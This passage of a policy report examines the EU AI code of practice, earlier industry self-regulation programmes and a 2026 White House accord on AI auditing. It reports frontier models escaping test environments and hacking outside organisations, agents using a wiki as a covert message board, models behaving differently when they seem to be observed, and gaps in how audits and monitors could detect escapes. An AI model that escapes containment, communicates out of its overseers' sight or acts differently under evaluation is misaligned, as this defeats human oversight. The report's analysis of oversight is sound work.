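Critics have attacked the code from opposite directions. Campaigners argue that companies weakened it. In 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, objected that model providers had better access to the drafting than civil society did. That spring, members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested that the third draft made it optional to assess some risks to fundamental rights and democracy.

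The code became less prescriptive as it was drafted. It was originally going to include key performance indicators, specific measures of whether a company had met each commitment. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) replaced them with sharper reporting duties and said they should not be expected in the final version. The number of safety commitments also fell from 16 in that draft to 10 in the final code, at least partly because some were merged. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* calls the outcome a compromise and notes that the list of risks companies must always assess almost never refers to fundamental rights, apart from a little under manipulation.

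Lobbying is a plausible cause of these changes, but the drafts do not prove it. Other considerations could also explain them. Fixed indicators would have become outdated quickly, and some safety researchers had their own reasons for wanting the chapter to focus on extreme risks. The chairs acknowledged "difficult trade-offs" but considered the safety chapter the best framework of its kind in the world.

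The rule on external evaluators is the best support for Meta's complaint that the code exceeds the law. Article 55 does not mention external evaluators, and the Act's explanatory text treats internal and independent external testing as alternatives, but the code makes external testing the default. The AI Office can reply that Article 55 requires companies to assess systemic risks, that a company's own tests may miss them, and that signing the code is voluntary.

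How voluntary the code is depends on what the AI Office asks of companies that don't sign it. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office expects companies to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". The Act requires them only to comply with its articles. If the Office measures every company against the chapters, Meta will face something close to the code without having signed it, and the code will in practice become a standard for the whole market.

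The two criticisms are compatible because the code asks for more on outside testing than the Act's wording does, and for less on fundamental rights than some of the Act's drafters wanted.

### The AI Office's first four months

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to issue fines under these rules, demand information, evaluate models, order a provider to reduce risks, and restrict a model or remove it from the market. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million, several hundred times California's maximum of $1 million per violation. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

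Just before the powers began, OpenAI published an account of how its practices matched the code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that there were two sets of questions (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The first required some developers of the most advanced models to explain how they prevented theft, how much access they gave external evaluators and how they monitored use after release. The second, on copyright, went to more than 30 companies, many of which had published no summary of their training data or had ignored informal enquiries.

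OpenAI and Anthropic drew closer attention because their models had broken into other organisations' systems during the summer. OpenAI's incidents included the attack on Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In September a Commission spokesman said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). By then OpenAI had filed an incident report about another episode, in which its agents used an Austrian wiki as a message board. The spokesman would not say when the report had arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met the duty to report without undue delay.

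Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* confirmed in November that the Commission, with questions contributed by the Scientific Panel, had asked the two companies about every case in which a model escaped containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed since. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

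Constantin reports an argument from lawyers that could limit these cases. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face happened during a test. However, Article 55 covers risks that "may stem from the development" of a model. A court might reconcile the two provisions by applying the Article 55 duty only to models that are eventually sold, or to later tests of models already on sale. A signatory to the code has promised to manage risks throughout development, but this voluntary promise cannot make the Act apply more widely. The incidents could still count against OpenAI if the tests revealed weak security around a model that it already sold in Europe.

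As of early December 2026, the AI Office does not appear to have announced any breach finding, restriction or fine, which is not surprising after four months. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft procedural rules that would normally give the Office five years to impose a fine. Six kinds of investigative step would each restart that period, up to a limit of ten years.

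A case could also end with a binding commitment. Before ordering a company to act, the Commission can hold a structured dialogue in which the company offers to change its conduct. Cornelißen notes that the Commission can then make the offer binding. A company that had publicly promised to keep its test models away from the internet could repeat the promise in this dialogue and then be legally required to keep it.

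The Office's ability to check what companies tell it is less certain. Companies can be fined for false or misleading answers, but this gives them a reason to be accurate only if someone might discover the error. In November, groups including The Future Society argued in an open letter, summarised by Uuk, that the most demanding duties still depend on providers' own declarations. They called for the EU to develop the capacity to verify figures such as computing use and test results. In 2025 the safety chapter's chairs had recommended 100 staff for the AI Office's safety unit and faster recruitment with better pay. The EU has made some progress. Its cybersecurity agency gained access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September and began testing both.

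### The missing European standards

The code was always meant to be temporary. The Future of Life Institute's *An introduction to Codes of Practice for the AI Act* describes it as a bridge between when the duties take effect and when harmonised standards are adopted. No harmonised standard for general-purpose models appears to exist yet, and the first standards planned under the Act cover other subjects.

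In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI systems, such as tools for hiring or medical diagnosis. The bodies missed the April 2025 deadline, partly because they could not simply adopt existing international standards such as ISO/IEC 42001. Those standards help an organisation manage its own risks, whereas the AI Act addresses harm to people's health, safety and rights. National delegations, most of whose experts had other jobs, also had to reach consensus on technical questions that researchers had not settled. In October 2025 the two bodies agreed to shorten their procedures, partly by letting some drafts skip a final vote.

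The EU then postponed the legal deadlines through the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026. It moved most of the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, it moved the date from August 2027 to August 2028. A main reason was that the standards meant to guide compliance would not have been ready in time.

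The amendment did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models or the AI Office's powers over them. Providers of these models already had a code, so the lack of standards was less of an obstacle. This suggests that a code written in about ten months can support enforcement while formal standards are still being developed.

When a harmonised standard for these models arrives, it will replace the code for the duties it covers. The standards committees will decide how much of the code to keep. Large developers can afford to send experts to years of meetings, while universities and campaign groups often cannot, so those developers may have more influence over the standard than they had over the code.

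## Earlier programmes in nuclear power, chemicals and online platforms

AI rules are too new for anyone to know how much harm they prevent, but older self-regulation programmes have track records. American nuclear utilities have inspected each other's plants since shortly after 1979, chemical companies adopted a common safety and pollution code in the late 1980s, and online platforms signed a European code on disinformation in 2018. In each case companies promised to do more than the law required, and the results differed widely.

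### How nuclear utilities inspect each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American utilities responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private body that inspects their plants alongside the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). According to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, the utilities gave INPO the authority to press individual members to change because they understood that one company's accident could turn the public against every reactor in the country.

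The utilities helped INPO write its performance objectives and committed to meeting them. INPO monitors operating data from every plant and periodically sends a team to inspect each one. The team includes staff on loan from other utilities, who know from their own work where problems tend to go unnoticed. According to slides from a talk at CSIS, the team looks for excellence, which is a higher standard than legal compliance, and INPO briefs the utility's chief executive as well as the plant's managers.

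INPO gives each plant a numerical grade, which it keeps from the public. Chief executives learn at a closed annual conference how their plants compare, and an executive whose plant has a poor grade has to face colleagues whose businesses that plant endangers. Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists the grades, their confidentiality, pressure from the industry and insurance rates among the things that hold members to account.

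Insurance gives INPO's grades financial consequences. US law makes reactor owners share the cost of a serious accident at any plant, so they in effect insure one another. Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, writes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. Insurers also use INPO's practices when setting premiums, according to Camacho (2026) in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*.

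INPO has no legal authority over utilities, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991), and it cannot bar anyone from the industry as FINRA can bar a stockbroker. It can, however, report its findings to the regulator, the NRC. It had done so twice by 2000, according to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. The NRC continued its own inspections and did not routinely rely on INPO's. The co-chairman of a presidential commission that considered a similar body for offshore oil drilling said that any such body would be in addition to strong federal regulation, Claims Journal (2010) reported.

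### Did INPO make reactors safer?

*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) is the main book on the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It describes an extraordinary transformation in how American utilities ran their reactors after Three Mile Island, and treats INPO as a surprising success for self-regulation. The United States has had no comparable accident since.

That record is encouraging but hard to interpret. American utilities have run roughly 100 reactors for 47 years, or about 4,700 reactor-years. If each reactor had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident every year, the chance of seeing none in that time would be

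e^(−4.7) ≈ 1%

The true risk was therefore almost certainly lower than that. If it was 1 in 5,000, the chance of seeing no accident would be about 39%, so the record is consistent with that level of risk. The record can't show what reduced the risk. Every utility joined INPO, so researchers have no non-members to compare them with, and the NRC tightened its own rules in the same years.

More frequent events give better evidence. A 1998 study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which Camacho cites, modelled INPO's effects and found that its work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. Fewer shutdowns suggest that a plant is better run. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, so much of what INPO asked for was in the utilities' financial interest.

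The Union of Concerned Scientists (2017) credits the NRC with later gains, because its inspection programme applies the same basic checks to every reactor, including those with good reputations. That programme began in 2000, so it cannot explain the improvements in the MIT study. Years of inspections by both bodies also failed to catch damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's steel lid.

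The NRC's current chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Nieh has also cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify reducing the NRC's own inspections, so his praise for INPO also supports those cuts. If INPO works partly because the NRC backs it, the cuts could weaken INPO's oversight as well as the NRC's.

New reactor companies are also less willing to join. In April 2026, only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors belonged to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. An adviser to one of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit to a framework without knowing how the NRC would oversee very small reactors. Most of these companies have never built a reactor, and a former NRC official told Camacho that newcomers who have not seen INPO's benefits are likely to regard it as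 red tape.

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, an Oxford study by Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), draws eight lessons for AI, four from nuclear power and four from aviation. It argues that voluntary programmes can apply companies' expertise to new risks, and makes recommendations to industry bodies and national regulators. But it selected two sectors in which industry bodies had been key to improving safety. These cases can show how self-regulation succeeds, but estimating how often it succeeds would also require cases where it failed.

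### Responsible Care

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The disaster damaged the whole industry's reputation. The share of Americans with a favourable view of chemical companies fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most people did not distinguish one company from another. The industry's main US trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded with a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

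Responsible Care had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. The codes specified what companies had to organise without setting the results they had to achieve. For example, members had to pursue "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", but each set its own target. King and Lenox point out that a company could have complied by phasing out a toxic solvent or by using less paper in its offices.

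Members assessed their own progress each year, and their chief executives signed the results. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it never had. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". This was partly because competition law often restricts how far companies in an industry can punish one another.

### Members' pollution and accidents

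US factories have to report their toxic emissions to the government, so researchers could check whether members became cleaner. King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. About 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and these members owned roughly a third of the plants.

The researchers weighted each chemical by its toxicity. They then estimated what a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that figure. From the start, members were dirtier than comparable firms, and they were also larger and better known.

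In King and Lenox's first model, members improved more slowly than non-members. The second model compared each firm with itself over time to remove the effect of lasting differences between firms, and the gap was no longer statistically significant. But this model can detect an effect only from firms that joined or left during the study, and few did. Neither model gave any evidence that members improved faster. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by almost half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise a large reduction even though non-members had matched it.

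Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, reached a harsher conclusion from data on 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with statistically equivalent plants. Pollution across their sample was falling by about 4% a year, so an increase of that size would cancel three to four years of that decline.

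Gamper-Rabindran and Finger try to separate the effect of joining from existing differences between firms that join and firms that don't. Suppose that local regulators push Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway. If Dow joins, its Louisiana plant becomes a member too, for reasons unrelated to that plant's own pollution. The researchers use such changes in membership to estimate its effect. The method fails if Dow also applies what it learned in New Jersey to the Louisiana plant. In an earlier version of the paper, they acknowledged the assumption that this doesn't happen and ran statistical tests of it.

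Responsible Care looks much better on accidents. The same two researchers studied 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership reduced accidents (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*). A likely reason for the difference is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own staff, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. Companies that meet to exchange good practice will probably adopt the practices that save them money, as the nuclear utilities did.

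### Selection and free riding

The pollution results could come from selection, meaning that different kinds of firm chose to join. Suppose that plants with old equipment cut their emissions by 2% a year and modern plants by 6%, whether or not they are members. If 80% of members' plants are old but only 20% of non-members' are, the average yearly cuts are

members: 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 6% = 2.8%

non-members: 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 6% = 5.2%

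Selection can make members appear to do worse than non-members even when a programme has had no effect. It can also make a programme look more effective than it is, if the firms that join were already planning to clean up. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger compared their results with and without a correction for selection and concluded that firms with more difficulty reducing pollution were more likely to join.

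Free riding is a different explanation, in which membership itself gives firms a reason to do less. Suppose cleaning up costs a company $1 million, and the resulting improvement in the industry's reputation is worth $15 million, split equally among its members. With 150 members, the company's share is $100,000, so it loses $900,000. If all 150 cleaned up, each would gain $14 million, but each would gain even more by leaving the work to the others. In an industry of ten firms, the company's share would be $1.5 million, so it would clean up without any threat of punishment.

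This kind of free riding explains why members might fail to improve. To explain why they might pollute more, King and Lenox suggest that membership works as a "smoke screen". Outsiders who cannot tell good members from bad ones may give them all the benefit of the doubt, which leaves each company under less pressure to improve. After an accident, a company can also cite its membership as evidence that it followed accepted practice. Campaigners and regulators may turn their attention to non-members, which would fit King and Lenox's finding that non-members' progress sped up after 1990 but members' did not.

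Selection and free riding were probably both at work. King and Lenox's first result is more vulnerable to selection. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger corrected for selection and still found higher pollution among members. Free riding is therefore the better explanation of their result, provided their assumption about separate plants holds.

### Outside certification from 2005

To try to fix the programme, the association announced in 2002 that members would need certificates from independent auditors. All members had to complete an audit between 2005 and 2007. According to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King's work with Michael Lenox had a direct role in the reform.

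*Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), a preliminary draft, uses data from 1995 to 2010 to compare members with other chemical plants before and after third-party certification began. Emissions fell in both groups. Members' emissions did not fall significantly faster after certification began, and they remained higher than other plants' throughout the period.

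This may be because auditors checked that a company had a system for setting environmental goals and assessing its progress, but no rule set how low its emissions should be. A company with modest goals could pass, as it can under the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001. However, Vidovic and colleagues note that the two most systematic studies of ISO 14001, a similar environmental standard, found that certified plants cut pollution more than others.

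The share of Responsible Care's original activities covered by government rules also rose from 13% in 1988 to 75% by 2002, according to figures that Vidovic and colleagues cite. Many of the voluntary practices therefore became legal duties, although the figures do not show that legislators took them from the programme. By 2002, auditors were often checking practices that the law also required of non-members.

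### The EU disinformation code

Google, Facebook, Twitter and other companies signed the EU's first Code of Practice on Disinformation in 2018. At the European Commission's request, signatories produced a stronger version in 2022. It covered areas such as political advertising, fact-checking and researchers' access to data, and many of its measures included specific figures for signatories to report. Each company chose which measures to accept, whereas signatories to the EU's AI code accept whole chapters.

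The reports that followed were uneven. Twitter's first one contained little specific information, and EUbusiness quotes the Commission's vice-president as "disappointed". *But did they really?* (Mündges and Park, 2024) examined the first reports from Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and Twitter and found that the companies had only partly met their reporting duties. The European Digital Media Observatory's *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025) assessed the first half of 2024. It found a "clear gap" between platforms' commitments and the evidence outsiders could verify, according to *Big Tech isn't doing enough to fight disinformation, EU body says* (Desmarais, 2025).

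Twitter, now X, left the code in May 2023. Nobody could fine it for leaving, but as The Verge Today's *EU criticizes X over levels of disinformation found on platform* noted, it still had to obey the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms.

The European Commission and a board of national regulators recognised the disinformation code under the Digital Services Act (DSA) on 13 February 2025, with effect from 1 July. As a result, according to the Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026), independent auditors check each year whether signatories keep their commitments, and the code serves as a benchmark for the legal duty in Article 35 of the DSA, which requires the largest platforms to reduce the risks they create for society. Signing remains voluntary, and the European Audiovisual Observatory (2025) notes that any signatory may still withdraw.

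### Promises dropped before the audits

Companies revised their commitments in January 2025, just before recognition. Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* compared the new commitments with those from 2022. The group, itself a signatory, found that the platforms' services accepted an average of 77 of 132 measures in 2022 and 53 in 2025, a fall of 31%.

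| Subject | Average measures accepted, 2022 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | 6.6 | 2.4 | −64% |
| Political advertising | 9.5 | 4.3 | −55% |
| Support for researchers | 7.5 | 3.5 | −52% |
| Where adverts appear | 6.6 | 4.1 | −38% |
| Tools for users | 10.0 | 6.7 | −33% |
| Monitoring of the code | 12.3 | 10.0 | −19% |

Companies mostly kept the measures for administering the code and dropped those that dealt with disinformation directly. YouTube and Google Search dropped all their fact-checking measures. Microsoft's three services each dropped at least half of their commitments. Every platform withdrew from a plan to fund an independent body that would vet researchers' requests for data. Meta kept most of its fact-checking commitments but warned that it might review them. TikTok made some of its fact-checking commitments conditional on its competitors doing the same.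 Several AI developers have put similar conditions in their safety frameworks.

Some of the reasons made sense. Google, Microsoft and TikTok said that promises about political adverts did not apply to them because they no longer accepted such adverts. Democracy Reporting International replies that a company still has to identify political adverts to ban them, and that advertisers got round TikTok's ban during Romanian elections. LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, called fact-checking disproportionate to its risks, although its own assessment had rated the risk of election misinformation as "high".

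LinkedIn also cited "auditing challenges" when it dropped its promise, complaining that terms such as "media literacy" and "critical thinking" were too vague. A vague promise places little burden on a company while nobody checks it. Once an auditor has to reach a verdict, the same wording becomes a legal risk, and the company has a reason to make the promise more precise or to drop it.

The timing suggests, but does not prove, that many of the withdrawals happened because binding audits were approaching. Platforms were also reacting to a new American administration hostile to European platform rules, and Meta had just announced the end of its fact-checking programme in the United States. By September 2025 European fact-checkers were complaining, in EFCSN's *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025), that some platforms had abandoned commitments while still presenting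 themselves as signatories.

### The first audits

Auditors had to cover the disinformation code for the first time in the 2025–2026 cycle, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. Platforms had published only some of that cycle's documents by 1 December 2026, and no findings on the code appear to have emerged. Scott and Jahangir (2026) add in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that the documents assess companies against the risks named in the DSA and do not address whether users are safe.

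A related code on hate speech went through partial audits a year earlier. Of the seven large platforms that had signed it, five included the results in their 2025 audit reports. TikTok had not yet done so, and X did not report on individual commitments.

Wider DSA audits show that an auditor can criticise a platform, but the platform can then replace the auditor. In X's first audit, FTI Consulting gave negative opinions, including on how the company managed risks to society, which the Commission was already investigating. X then hired a different auditor. Of 19 platforms and search engines that had published two rounds of reports, only X and AliExpress had changed auditors, according to the DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). X may have had reasons other than the negative opinions, but platforms choose and pay their auditors, and experiments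 in other industries have found that this arrangement can bias audits.

FTI also judged Pornhub non-compliant on protecting children two years in a row. Pornhub still refuses to check the age of all its users, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites. An auditor can only report such a refusal, and punishing it is up to the Commission. The Commission has used the DSA to fine AliExpress €550 million over illegal and unsafe products. In August 2026 it added ChatGPT to the list of very large search engines it supervises under the Act (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*), so the largest AI chatbot now comes under this audit system.

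### Which features mattered

| | INPO | Responsible Care | EU disinformation code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could a company pick its promises? | Not in practice | No, but it set its own targets | Yes |
| Who checked? | Staff from other utilities, with separate NRC inspections | The companies, then outside auditors from 2005 | The companies, then outside auditors from the 2025–2026 cycle |
| What could a company lose? | Insurance, standing among its peers, permission to operate | Membership, though the association expelled nobody | Fines under the DSA if its risk measures are inadequate |
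| Result | Fewer unexpected shutdowns | Fewer accidents, but no less pollution | 31% fewer promises before audits began |

INPO probably succeeded mainly because insurers and the NRC could impose sanctions from outside the industry based on inspectors' findings. King and Lenox report that Rees later called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Responsible Care fits this explanation, since it had no such sanctions and its members polluted no less than other firms. The EU code shows that sanctions are not enough. The DSA allows heavy fines, but the platforms reduced their exposure by promising less. A nuclear utility could not do the same, because it needed insurance to stay in business.

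Responsible Care required no particular result, and this affected its record on pollution more than any other feature. Adding auditors in 2005 made little difference because they had no pollution limit to enforce. INPO, by contrast, graded how well a plant ran. But measurable requirements also need someone to enforce them. Platforms supplied only part of the detailed figures that the 2022 disinformation code called for.

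The disinformation code shrank because companies could drop individual promises just as those promises became enforceable. Removing that choice would not have been enough, because the chemical industry's programme fell short even though every member of its association had to accept all six codes. Californian AI developers have a choice similar to the platforms' because they may weaken their published frameworks, and Illinois's auditors could end up in the same position as the chemical industry's auditors.

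### Where the comparison with AI fails

Having few frontier developers should, in theory, make free riding less tempting. But Rees also attributed INPO's success to weak competition between utilities, many of which had regional monopolies and gained nothing from another's delay. AI developers compete for the same customers, and an inspector on loan from a rival would see valuable secrets. Having few firms also makes a programme harder to evaluate. King and Lenox could compare thousands of plants, while a study of a dozen AI developers could hardly separate the effect of a code from the other differences between them.

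Nuclear inspectors can count emergency shutdowns, and chemical plants report their emissions in pounds. AI has no agreed measure of safety that would let an inspector grade two developers on the same scale. A count of reported incidents would partly reflect how hard each company looks for incidents and how openly it reports them.

A reactor's design changes little over decades of operation, so lessons from one plant stay useful at others for years. Even so, INPO is struggling to adapt its methods to new kinds of reactor. AI developers replace their leading models within months, and a test that exposed a danger in one model may be useless on its successor.

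Foreign competition also matters less in nuclear power than in AI. A utility in Pennsylvania does not lose customers to a plant in China, and the NRC can close any reactor in the United States. By contrast, Chinese developers offer AI models that anyone can download, and an American self-regulatory body would have no insurer or regulator to call on against a company abroad. Chemical companies did face foreign competitors, and versions of Responsible Care spread to many countries, but the code was easy to adopt abroad because it carried no sanctions.

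## The 2026 White House accord and its outside auditors

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a one-page agreement on controlling the companies' most advanced models. The White House also calls it the Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to have outside auditors check their safety controls. The 2023 White House commitments had included outside red teaming but no audits. In the chemical industry, auditors achieved little because they had no pollution limit to enforce, so the value of the new promise depends on what the AI auditors examine and who can act on their findings.

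### Four layers of control

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that four chief executives signed the accord: Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and xAI's Elon Musk also signed, according to the same article. White House statements in December list SpaceX, which now owns xAI, instead of xAI. Microsoft and Amazon made the 2023 commitments but reportedly did not sign the accord.

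The accord has "four layers of controls and audits". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes much of the text. Each company should:

1. Set up "robust internal controls" to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they pursue the goals the developer intended) during training and deployment. The controls should cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
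2. "Empower an internal team" to make sure that the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended" and that the company fixes any problems.
3. "Partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether the same controls are operating as intended.
4. Give an "independent committee of the board of directors" the job of receiving reports from all these people and making sure the company fixes what they find.

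Large companies already control their accounts in much this way. Staff follow set procedures for recording transactions, internal auditors check the procedures, an outside accounting firm checks the accounts, and both sets of auditors report to a committee of directors.

The line about hacking is a response to the summer's security incidents, in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached beyond their test environments. By late September, Anthropic alone had reported four cases.

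Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that, on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, OpenAI staff saw the danger but could not get anyone to act. A board committee that hears directly from such staff could help, because executives would no longer decide which warnings reach the board. How independent the committee can be varies between companies. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg controls most of the votes that elect the directors.

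### "Morally binding"

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, but it is not legally binding. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it, and that Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". According to the accord's text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations.

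The companies could still face legal consequences for lying about the accord. Google, Meta and Nvidia have public shareholders, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares in September. If one of them told investors that an outside auditor had approved its controls when none had, the investors could sue. The Federal Trade Commission could treat a similar claim to customers as deception. Openly missing a deadline would not expose a company to these claims, because it would not deceive anyone.

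The administration has assigned follow-up to a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Trump announced that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would lead it (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). In October the task force told AI companies to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The warning is somewhat credible because the commission's chairman can open a deception case and the Commerce Department had already used export controls against Anthropic in June. However, nobody has said which of these powers, if any, the government would use against a company that ignored the accord.

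### The December timetable

The September text contained no dates. On 3 December the task force met the six companies and they agreed on five dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them, based on the White House's statement.

| Deadline | Promise | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the team can stop a test or a release |
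| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, and what the audit must cover |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | When the controls must be working |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | Who decides whether the minimum is high enough |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | Whether outsiders learn the result |

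The accord sets no deadline for finishing an audit. A company could sign a contract with an auditor on 31 December, receive the report in 2028 and still keep its promise.

The schedule is also awkward because auditors normally compare what a company does with a written standard, and these auditors may start work a month before the standards exist. The board committee may review compliance on the day the standards are due, without an audit report. The January meeting will probably cover whether the company has set up the four layers rather than whether they work.

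The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the controls will monitor models "around critical areas". *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that nobody has yet defined those areas and that the task force will now communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum. This arrangement could help the companies agree on common standards. It also gives an association of the companies under audit an early say in what the auditors will look for.

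By early December, none of the six companies appears to have named the auditor it will hire. Once a company does, outsiders will be able to look up what other work the auditor does for it.

### What "operating as intended" covers

Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether controls work as intended, but the company decides what each control is intended to do. Suppose a developer installs software that raises an alarm when a model under test contacts an outside computer, and has an employee read the alarms once a week. If the software works and the employee reads the alarms every Monday, the control is working as intended, even though a model's escape on a Tuesday would go unnoticed for six days.

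To judge whether a weekly check is good enough, an auditor would need a stricter brief and a standard that the company did not write, such as a rule that someone must respond to such an alarm within an hour. The "minimum internal standards" due in January could include such a rule, but each company may write its own standards, as developers do under Illinois's audit law.

The accord lets a company choose between an "auditor" and an "evaluator", which are often different professions. An accounting or security firm can examine records and procedures but may know little about how a model behaves, while a research group that tests models may never have examined a company's management. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that both kinds of expertise are necessary and that neither qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system. The point is sound, although Desai's firm sells AI audits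 and would profit from stricter rules about who may do them.

### Testing a model, auditing a company, checking a claim

People use "audit" to describe three different jobs. An example from the summer's incidents shows how they differ. Suppose a developer announces that none of its models has reached the internet from a test environment since September.

Testing the model means putting it in a sealed environment, giving it a task it could solve more easily by breaking out, and watching what it does. This shows whether the model tends to escape, and an outsider can do it with access to the model alone. It does not show whether the company's real test environments are secure.

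To audit the company's processes, an auditor reads the procedures for running those environments, interviews the engineers and checks whether anyone responded to past alarms. Good procedures make an escape less likely, but they do not prove that none happened.

To check the claim itself, the auditor needs the records of what the models did. Say the company ran 10,000 tests and a model reached the internet in 20 of them. An auditor who examines 100 records chosen at random has a 99% chance of missing any particular escape. The chance of finding at least one of the 20 is therefore

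1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18%

The auditor would have to examine about 1,400 records to raise that chance to 95%. Software could search all 10,000, but even a complete search would miss the 20 records if the company removed them before handing over the rest. The auditor would then need a second source of evidence that the company could not easily alter, such as network logs held by another firm.

The accord mainly calls for the second job, an audit of processes, but the White House's December statement says the auditor will "monitor model safety". An auditor who took that literally would help run the controls and then judge whether they worked.

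### Testing a model that may know it is being tested

Models can complicate an audit by answering differently depending on who appears to be asking. In August 2026 researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, gave models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that models gave more cautious answers to users who appeared to work for AI companies, though the average effect was small. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person, but newer models' reasoning no longer does, so testers have more trouble spotting the change in behaviour.

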